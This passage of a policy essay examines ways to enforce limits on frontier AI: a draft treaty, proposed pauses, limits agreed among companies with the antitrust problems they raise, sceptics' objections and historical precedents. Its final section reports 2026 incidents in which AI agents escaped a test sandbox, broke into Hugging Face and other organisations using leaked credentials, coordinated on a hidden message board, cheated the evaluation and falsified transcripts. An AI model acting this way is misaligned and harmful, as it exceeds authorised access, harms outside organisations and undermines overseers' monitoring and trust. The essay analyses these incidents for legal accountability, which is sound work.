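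Under Article IX, each country would set its own penalties for individuals, severe enough to deter them. The commentary cites the prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and suggests that members consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They also suggest paying researchers to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet nuclear scientists.

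Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they accept them here because the alternative would eventually be to monitor home computers, which they consider wrong and perhaps impossible. American courts might strike down the restrictions. Mark and Scher concluded that a general ban on publishing AI research would probably violate the First Amendment, and a treaty would not help, because the courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights. The draft's restrictions are modeled on the rule that makes nuclear weapons data secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional.

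### What happens to a state that refuses

Suppose satellite images suggest that a member is training a banned model in a hidden data centre. Under Article XI, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If the Executive Council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The council acts only by consensus, so it could not find the United States or China in breach against that country's will.

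Article XII lets a single member act without waiting for the council if it has credible evidence that any country, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. The member may sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions. It must also limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

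The council could amend the agreement by consensus under Article XIV. A country could leave under Article XV with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other countries could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

### What enforcement assumes

The agreement depends on AI chips remaining hard to make. Chip design, manufacturing and lithography are near-monopolies, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain, and that a new kind of AI that needed few chips would be much harder to control.

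An enforced halt also depends on the United States and China wanting one at the same time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let everyone else continue, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their co-author Abecassis compares the proposal to a defensive military alliance, which former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests building up to a halt in steps, starting with a joint promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then advance notice of large training runs, and finally limits both sides can verify.

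Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was ready to agree to a halt in 2025. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI and called efforts to limit it part of a "conspiracy", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Finally, the threat of force has to be believable. The United States could plausibly threaten a small country's only large data centre, but it and China could not easily threaten each other's, because both have nuclear weapons. The threat is therefore weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence, and the agreement would restrain them mainly while each feared the technology more than it feared the other. Weaker countries may also resist. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

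The draft may also have come too late in one respect. It controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do this, governments would also have to supervise their use, which would be more invasive. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. SmarterX reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

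### Whether a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would drive dangerous work underground and abroad, to people who care less about safety. This is a strong objection to a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues agree that such a pause would fail, which is why their draft covers secret projects and countries that refuse to join. But their reply depends on how well the halt is enforced. If inspectors missed one large project, the halt would stop the more cautious developers and leave that project in the lead.

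Belrose also thinks safety research needs capable models to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, she writes, researchers worried about AI risk had no such model and worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Under a halt now, researchers could still study existing models, so those conditions would not return, but they could not study the more capable models whose behaviour worries them most.

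Scher and colleagues consider it reckless to build those models to study them. Some companies hope that early human-level AI will do the safety research itself, but that AI would have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable, before anyone had solved the safety problem it was working on. Testing either view would mean taking the risk that the two sides disagree about.

Other critics fear that AI would leap forward when a pause ended. Chips and algorithms would continue to improve during a pause that stopped only large training runs. If efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a developer could do with one chip what had once taken 243. Companies would rush to use those gains, and AI would advance suddenly, when it might otherwise have advanced in small steps that left time to find and fix problems.

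The draft addresses this by also restricting research on algorithms and chips, and by allowing the Executive Council to cap chip production. It allows a gradual restart through a single, globally supervised AI project. But its main text lets factories keep making AI chips, so without a cap the world could end the halt with far more computing power than it had at the start.

A halt might also never end. The draft has no expiry date, and *An International Agreement* suggests several conditions for lifting the ban, including years of success in solving alignment problems, but does not settle them. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that it is unclear whether countries will ever lift their bans on human cloning. If advanced AI would have cured major diseases, a permanent halt would lead to many avoidable deaths. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a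 non-profit research group, proposes a compromise that would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries.

### Whether only a bad pause is available

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht objects to a pause on political grounds in his essay "Press Play To Continue". According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critical response, Leicht thinks AI development is going fairly well because several developers compete, democracies control the chip supply, and there is little unused computing power that could fuel a sudden leap. He thinks a pause would put those advantages at risk. He adds that only the more radical wings of the two American parties support one.

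His critic objects that this treats a pause as a new draw from the same set of possible futures. A pause need not be random if governments use the time to prepare, as MIRI intends. The critic also discusses a second-best option, a US pause with verifiable export controls to hold other countries back.

A comment in the same discussion defends Leicht's argument by considering whose votes a pause would need. Many voters dislike AI for ordinary reasons and would be satisfied with a national ban. Verifiable export controls are difficult and slow to set up, and winning those votes doesn't require them. Safety advocates might join the coalition expecting national-security officials to make the pause international later, and discover too late that the officials would not.

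American politics in 2026 gives this argument some support. If Congress passed the Sanders bill and talks with other countries failed, the United States would have the unilateral pause that Leicht fears and that MIRI considers inadequate. *Pacing the Frontier*, however, called for an international effort from the start, and the employees who signed it include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Neither kind of pause has been tried, because the president opposes both.

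### Limits agreed among companies

Companies could also slow down by agreement, without a treaty or a new law. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why they might need such an agreement. Many people in the industry think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals.

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers share limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argue that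 people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if its goals were perfectly aligned with theirs. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

The limits need a measure of ability that every company can use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words,

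perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

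Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Both companies track the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but argues against using it as a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks.

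Data on open-weight models suggest that a limit on perplexity would slow progress but not stop it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models with the same underlying perplexity. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, progress that now takes one year would take about two under a strict cap. It might take less, since companies would move money and staff into methods the cap didn't restrict. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those companies.

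Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, is more dismissive, and in a 2026 commentary calls the OpenAI proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies do wait for adequate safeguards, but the proposal has no equivalent of MIRI's inspectors or sanctions. A company that wanted to pass a limit could announce that its safeguards were ready, and its rivals could not stop it.

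### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to develop AI more slowly, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

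Huamani reports that the case rests largely on events of 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed within hours. The plaintiffs also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, which mentions the "intense competitive pressure" on companies not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

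American antitrust law punishes agreements that restrain trade, but several executives publicly praising the same idea may not count as an agreement. If a court found one, the companies could not rely on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers and rejected the argument that competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

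Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

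A limit set by law would avoid this problem, since the plaintiffs accept that governments may regulate AI. Companies could also try to avoid it by acting separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as a set of common limits that each lab could adopt on its own. That may be safer in court, but a company could then drop its limit as soon as a competitor pulled ahead.

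## The case that law cannot hold back frontier AI

Sceptics expect countries, like companies, to abandon limits on AI once a rival pulls ahead. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, makes this argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, and notes that many already do, but he denies that any one jurisdiction can limit which capabilities exist in the world.

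### Why development may be out of reach

Much of the knowledge needed to build frontier AI is public. Researchers have published the design of the transformer, the method of training models on human feedback, and the scaling laws that predict how a model improves with more computation. Even if a government stops a company from selling a product, researchers in other countries will still know how to build one.

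The equipment used to train AI models is on general sale. Koonin writes that for a determined developer "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". A data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, whereas inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant and weigh its output. The finished model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it in seconds.

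Koonin also counts dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions working on frontier AI, most of them outside any one regulator's jurisdiction. Banks submit to supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model.

He mentions the technology's speed only in passing, as one reason compulsory safety tests before release would probably not work. Winter and Bullock make more of it in *Radical Optionality*. They expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate, even for a new technology, and point out how badly experts can misjudge a technology's growth. For more than a decade, forecasts showed solar power levelling off or declining while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law also has to predict how far the technology will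 have advanced by then.

Countries could in principle overcome the problem of borders by agreeing on common limits. Koonin doubts that they would keep to them, and compares AI with climate change, where emissions kept rising despite repeated agreements. The temptation to cheat would be stronger with AI because it also brings military power. Authoritarian states could secretly break limits that democracies were openly obeying. Voters would also object. Most countries lose little by giving up nuclear weapons, but limits on AI would bring protests from cancer doctors, farmers and teachers.

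Koonin still wants some regulation. American developers would have to keep records of their models' capabilities, test results and accidents, and share them confidentially with a government body that could require changes. Governments would protect power grids and other infrastructure against AI attacks, and seek narrow international agreements, for example against AI built to design biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating the large developer as a company instead of regulating its models or their uses, an option that Koonin's division between use and development leaves out.

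Even if law cannot prevent more capable AI forever, it may still affect how soon such AI arrives, who builds it and what precautions they take. Koonin's reasons mainly concern prevention. When he warns against rules that would slow only Western companies, he assumes that rules can slow those companies.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions would fail, but they would oppose most of them even if they worked. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue against nonproliferation, meaning any policy that tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build it, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. They say that criminals would ignore the licences and that, as training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce the policy.

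They also consider nonproliferation brittle. If a country relies on keeping a dangerous model secret, one theft can undo its defence. If most businesses use the same few models, one flaw exposes all those businesses, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation would also let fewer researchers study the models closely and give more power to the companies that held them.

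They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A would-be bioterrorist who gets advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, and these measures work whether the advice came from an AI model or a textbook.

Their best evidence comes from computer security. Programmers have long used fuzzers, tools that feed software enormous numbers of inputs until something breaks, to find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but software makers used them too, with better access to their own code, and they became a standard part of defence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay by the same two authors, concedes that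 such transitions were not painless. In the early years of internet worms and viruses, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Resilience also requires better defences at thousands of hospitals, schools and small utilities, many of which already struggle to protect themselves, whereas a restriction falls on a few rich developers. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund and coordinate the work, but admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. They suspect that this is why politicians find restrictions tempting, since a president can impose one alone.

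Their position leaves law a substantial role. They support mandatory transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection, all of which appear in some form in California's SB 53. They offer less against a system that escapes human control. In 2025 they called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they considered, and acknowledged that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence.

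### How many could build a frontier model

Koonin's figure of hundreds of institutions fits AI research better than frontier development. By Epoch AI's counts, there are about eleven frontier developers, all of them American or Chinese. Others can learn the published methods, but that does not give them the chips needed to build frontier models.

A customer with a credit card would struggle to rent enough chips to train a frontier model unnoticed. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 and perform about 10²² operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, within 100 days would take roughly 700 such clusters, or 11,200 chips, costing about $350 million. Renting them would cost less, but the cloud company would notice an order of that size. The leading developers have probably moved well beyond that scale.

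Still, many governments and large companies could afford $350 million, so the number of frontier developers could grow if chips were freely available, which they are not. American export controls have so far helped to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although those rivals are finding ways around them. This is evidence that a law has affected the pace of frontier development, if only in China.

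The sceptics' case is stronger once somebody has built a model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the public can get capabilities close to the frontier within a few months at most, through open-weight models and paid access. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, describes the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks among the world's ten most capable models. DeepSeek has published all the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

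With open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier, no plan to keep a capability secret for years can work. Rules on the leading developers can still slow open-weight models, which depend on those developers to advance the frontier. If every leading company had to spend six more months on testing, the open-weight copies would probably arrive later too, unless a company outside the rules overtook the leaders. MIRI estimates that China is about six months behind, which puts a rough limit on how much delay American law can achieve by itself.

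### Whether rival states refuse all restraint

China has written many rules for AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China's commerce and science ministries published draft controls on exporting 40 technologies on 16 October 2026, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The table gives the main provisions on AI.

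| Treatment under the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Models trained on core national data; high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work; AI that writes and mutates malicious code |
| Licence needed | Core technology of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten; agents that can reliably plan 20 or more steps; AI-assisted searches for software flaws |
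| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
| No control | Access through apps, websites or programming interfaces; technology that is already public |

The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including attacks on infrastructure by AI that writes its own malicious software. But the draft governs who may receive the technology and does not limit how capable a model a Chinese company may build. It also does little to slow the spread of open-weight models. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the interim rules and completed their open-source releases within a week.

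The supply of Chinese open-weight models nevertheless depends on Beijing's consent. Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a July Reuters report cited by AsiaOne. Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's support for open source the same month. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, says Beijing supports open source because it could bring other countries onto Chinese technology, and expects Beijing to press that advantage for as long as it can. If the government changed its mind, the gap between frontier models and those anyone can download might widen considerably.

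China's domestic rules come closer to the restraint that sceptics say rivals will refuse. In July 2026 China introduced measures on AI ethics, agents and chatbots that imitate people (Zhao, *China's new AI rules*). Xi's speech called for new laws and systems for monitoring AI risks. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) summarises an opinion on liability from the Supreme People's Court. Under that opinion, victims of generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault, much as plaintiffs must in American negligence cases, and developers and providers owe more care when a system is more autonomous.

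The case of the Chinese start-up Manus tests Koonin's point about moving abroad. Manus became well known for an AI agent in early 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, 荣 reports. In August, Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again. Leaving China had not put the company beyond Chinese law, but the order applied to the sale and left Manus free to develop agents.

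None of this refutes Koonin's doubts about a treaty. China regulates AI where that protects the state or its citizens, but it has not agreed to limit its most capable models. The US and China have taken small steps together. They agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons and, in September 2026, set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.

### When racing makes sense

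Koonin expects countries to race because an advantage in AI is worth so much. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, questions this with a simple game. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, supposes that two rivals each decide whether to build an advanced AI. Building costs one unit. A country that builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if either builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units and nobody gains anything. One country's average result is then:

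| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each country does best by matching the other, so it has no reason to build if it expects the other to hold back, but it would lose too much by stopping if it expects a race.

The result depends on the chance of disaster, p, and the loss it would cause, D. Building alone then yields

9(1 − p) − (D + 1)p = 9 − (D + 10)p

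With Grace's loss of ten units, building alone is the better choice until p reaches 45 percent. If the disaster would mean a loss of 100 units, that threshold falls to about 8 percent. If the rival builds anyway, building too is the better choice until p reaches 90 percent, whatever the size of the loss.

Grace invented the numbers to show that an arms race is only one of several possible situations. Governments also act on the risk they perceive, and a president who dismisses the danger will see an ordinary arms race. The game still helps explain why China might accept limits it would never adopt alone, if it could check on the United States.

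### What happened to other technologies

Grace argues more broadly that societies often restrain valuable technologies. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Safety fears have slowed nuclear power and genetically modified food. She also lists fracking, but that example better supports Koonin's argument. France banned fracking in 2011 while American production boomed, so the ban affected where companies drilled more than whether they drilled.

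Nuclear arms control is the usual model for controlling a dangerous technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and today there are nine nuclear powers. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal, and Libya abandoned its programme in 2003. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. Koonin concludes that the regime did not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and slowed it only where the United States and its allies kept up the pressure.

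Nuclear enforcement worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly hard to hide. Koonin says AI has no such bottleneck. That seems right for finished models, but training new ones does seem to have one, because it depends on scarce chips and vast data centres. Chips also have many ordinary uses, though, so a country would find it far harder to give up computers than enriched uranium, and satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing.

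The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst precedent for a treaty. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but it was already building a secret network of laboratories behind a civilian front, Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

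The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. AI shares the second difficulty, since the same data centre can run a permitted project or a banned one. The countries that drafted the convention chose to leave out inspectors, whereas MIRI's treaty would include them. Even so, a government hid a huge programme for more than 15 years, which is a reason to doubt that a large secret project would come to light quickly.

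The controls on encryption failed most completely. The United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. After defeats in court and complaints from industry, the government moved most encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and relaxed the remaining controls in 2000.

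The program was small enough to copy in minutes and ran on a home computer, and banks and shops needed encryption. Open-weight models are much larger but just as easy to copy, so a ban on sharing a published model would probably fail for the same reason, though the comparison does not extend to training a frontier model. The encryption rules could not contain the technology, but they changed how companies built it and made it less safe. While the rules lasted, American companies shipped deliberately weakened software to foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weakened version.

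Grace's most useful example is germline editing, which changes genes that children will pass on to their descendants. Grace wrote in 2022 that countries barely pursued such techniques, even though they had no explicit agreement and might have gained a competitive advantage. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

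Prison probably did less to discourage embryo editing than the disapproval most scientists already felt. An experimenter also needs a clinic and willing parents, and can hardly win credit in secret. Frontier AI developers depend on skilled staff too, and some of those staff want to slow down. But nobody was offering geneticists billions of dollars to edit embryos, and no army thought it would lose a war without embryo editing. The law also acted only after the children had been born, and a response that late would not prevent the disasters that advocates of an AI halt fear.

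### What a delay is worth

Grace describes a habit of treating temporary delays as if they were no delay at all. Her history of penicillin shows that smaller obstacles can delay a technology even when demand for it is high. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

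Even a delay of a few months can be useful if defenders have work to do in that time. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and its developer must give security teams access 90 days before anyone else. The rule does not stop open-weight models from gaining the same ability later, but hospitals may have repaired the worst flaws by then. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluations before release could give defenders time in this way. They object to restrictions that governments would have to keep tightening to hold a capability back indefinitely.

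The same delay helps much less if a single copy of a system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A few months would help only if researchers used them to learn how to control the system. Otherwise a government would need to keep every developer from building it for as long as the danger lasted. The sceptics' case is strongest against that kind of permanent, worldwide ban.

Governments therefore have to choose a policy before they know which kind of danger they face. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging open models for now while preparing to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But a change could affect only models that companies had not yet published.

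## Whether existing law reaches developers: the AI agent intrusions of 2026

A law can change what a developer does only if it covers that conduct, so coverage is the first link in the enforcement chain. In the summer of 2026, three frontier developers disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A person who did this on purpose would probably have committed a crime, but it was much less clear which laws, if any, the companies had broken.

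### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. In a statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped from an environment with no direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They also used login details they found exposed online to enter four accounts on four other services.

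OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. Over several days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that its customers' data was not affected. It has since locked away the research model's weights and delayed some training runs.

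Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that found and used an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many already had the hidden data, because they had found an easier way to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would mark the test, because they wrongly assumed it would check their methods as well as their answers. METR took no payment for this work, but OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public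 information from their report.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, which would matter to any claim of carelessness. By its own account, one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the managers handling the problem did not know about the message board. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later.

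OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments, had left the machines connected.

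Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already described. Two days later Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to question how the company isolated its models and authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

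### Lawsuits and prosecutions

Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than sue, and OpenAI let it join a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Slabe points out that outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face recovered its losses privately.

If Hugging Face had sued for negligence, the warnings in May and June would have helped it argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. But its loss seems to have been mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, which negligence law may not cover. Strict liability would have made a claim easier to win, but someone would still have had to sue.

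This is awkward for Weil's proposal, which relies on smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of larger ones. Such an accident happened, the company responsible was rich and publicly admitted its part, and the victim still preferred a partnership to a lawsuit. His scheme depends on the chance of an accident that leads to a claim, which may be well below the chance of an accident.

Criminal law did not clearly apply either. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and led to an indictment or sanctions. But the Act punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging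 Face.

During the attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked password against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". If a human hacker had written that, prosecutors would use it as evidence of a guilty mind, but an agent's note does not show what anyone at OpenAI intended. Slabe concludes that no existing offence squarely fits, so he proposes a failure-to-prevent offence.

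### Reporting laws that wait for harm

The newest state laws, written with frontier developers in mind, require them to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force) and Illinois's SB 315 all define such incidents in the same way. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the intrusion under any of the three.

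The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines. Nothing in the public accounts of the intrusion suggests such harm. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the incident meets three conditions.

| Condition | Reasons to think the incident met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
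| The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents bypassed their restrictions, and Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated | The falsification was small in scale, and the agents may simply have tried every available way to pass the test |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking in a closed environment, not deception or attacks on real companies | The agents were taking a hacking test with safeguards reduced |
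| The incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world | Nobody was hurt, the financial loss was limited, and most improvements in AI add some risk |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified transcripts reported in August make the first condition easier to meet. The third is still the hardest to meet, because the developer must judge how much one incident reveals about future disasters. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also concludes that the incident probably fell below the states' thresholds. KQED reads the second condition more strictly than Arnold and Llerena do, and reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

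Even a compulsory report would have told officials very little, since the laws require little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI voluntarily published far more. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose information face more scrutiny than those that don't. They think incident reports are meant to help officials work out how dangerous an event was, so they object to laws that require a report only once the developer knows this.

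### Older consumer law

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of hacking evaluation until it could show that it could run them safely.

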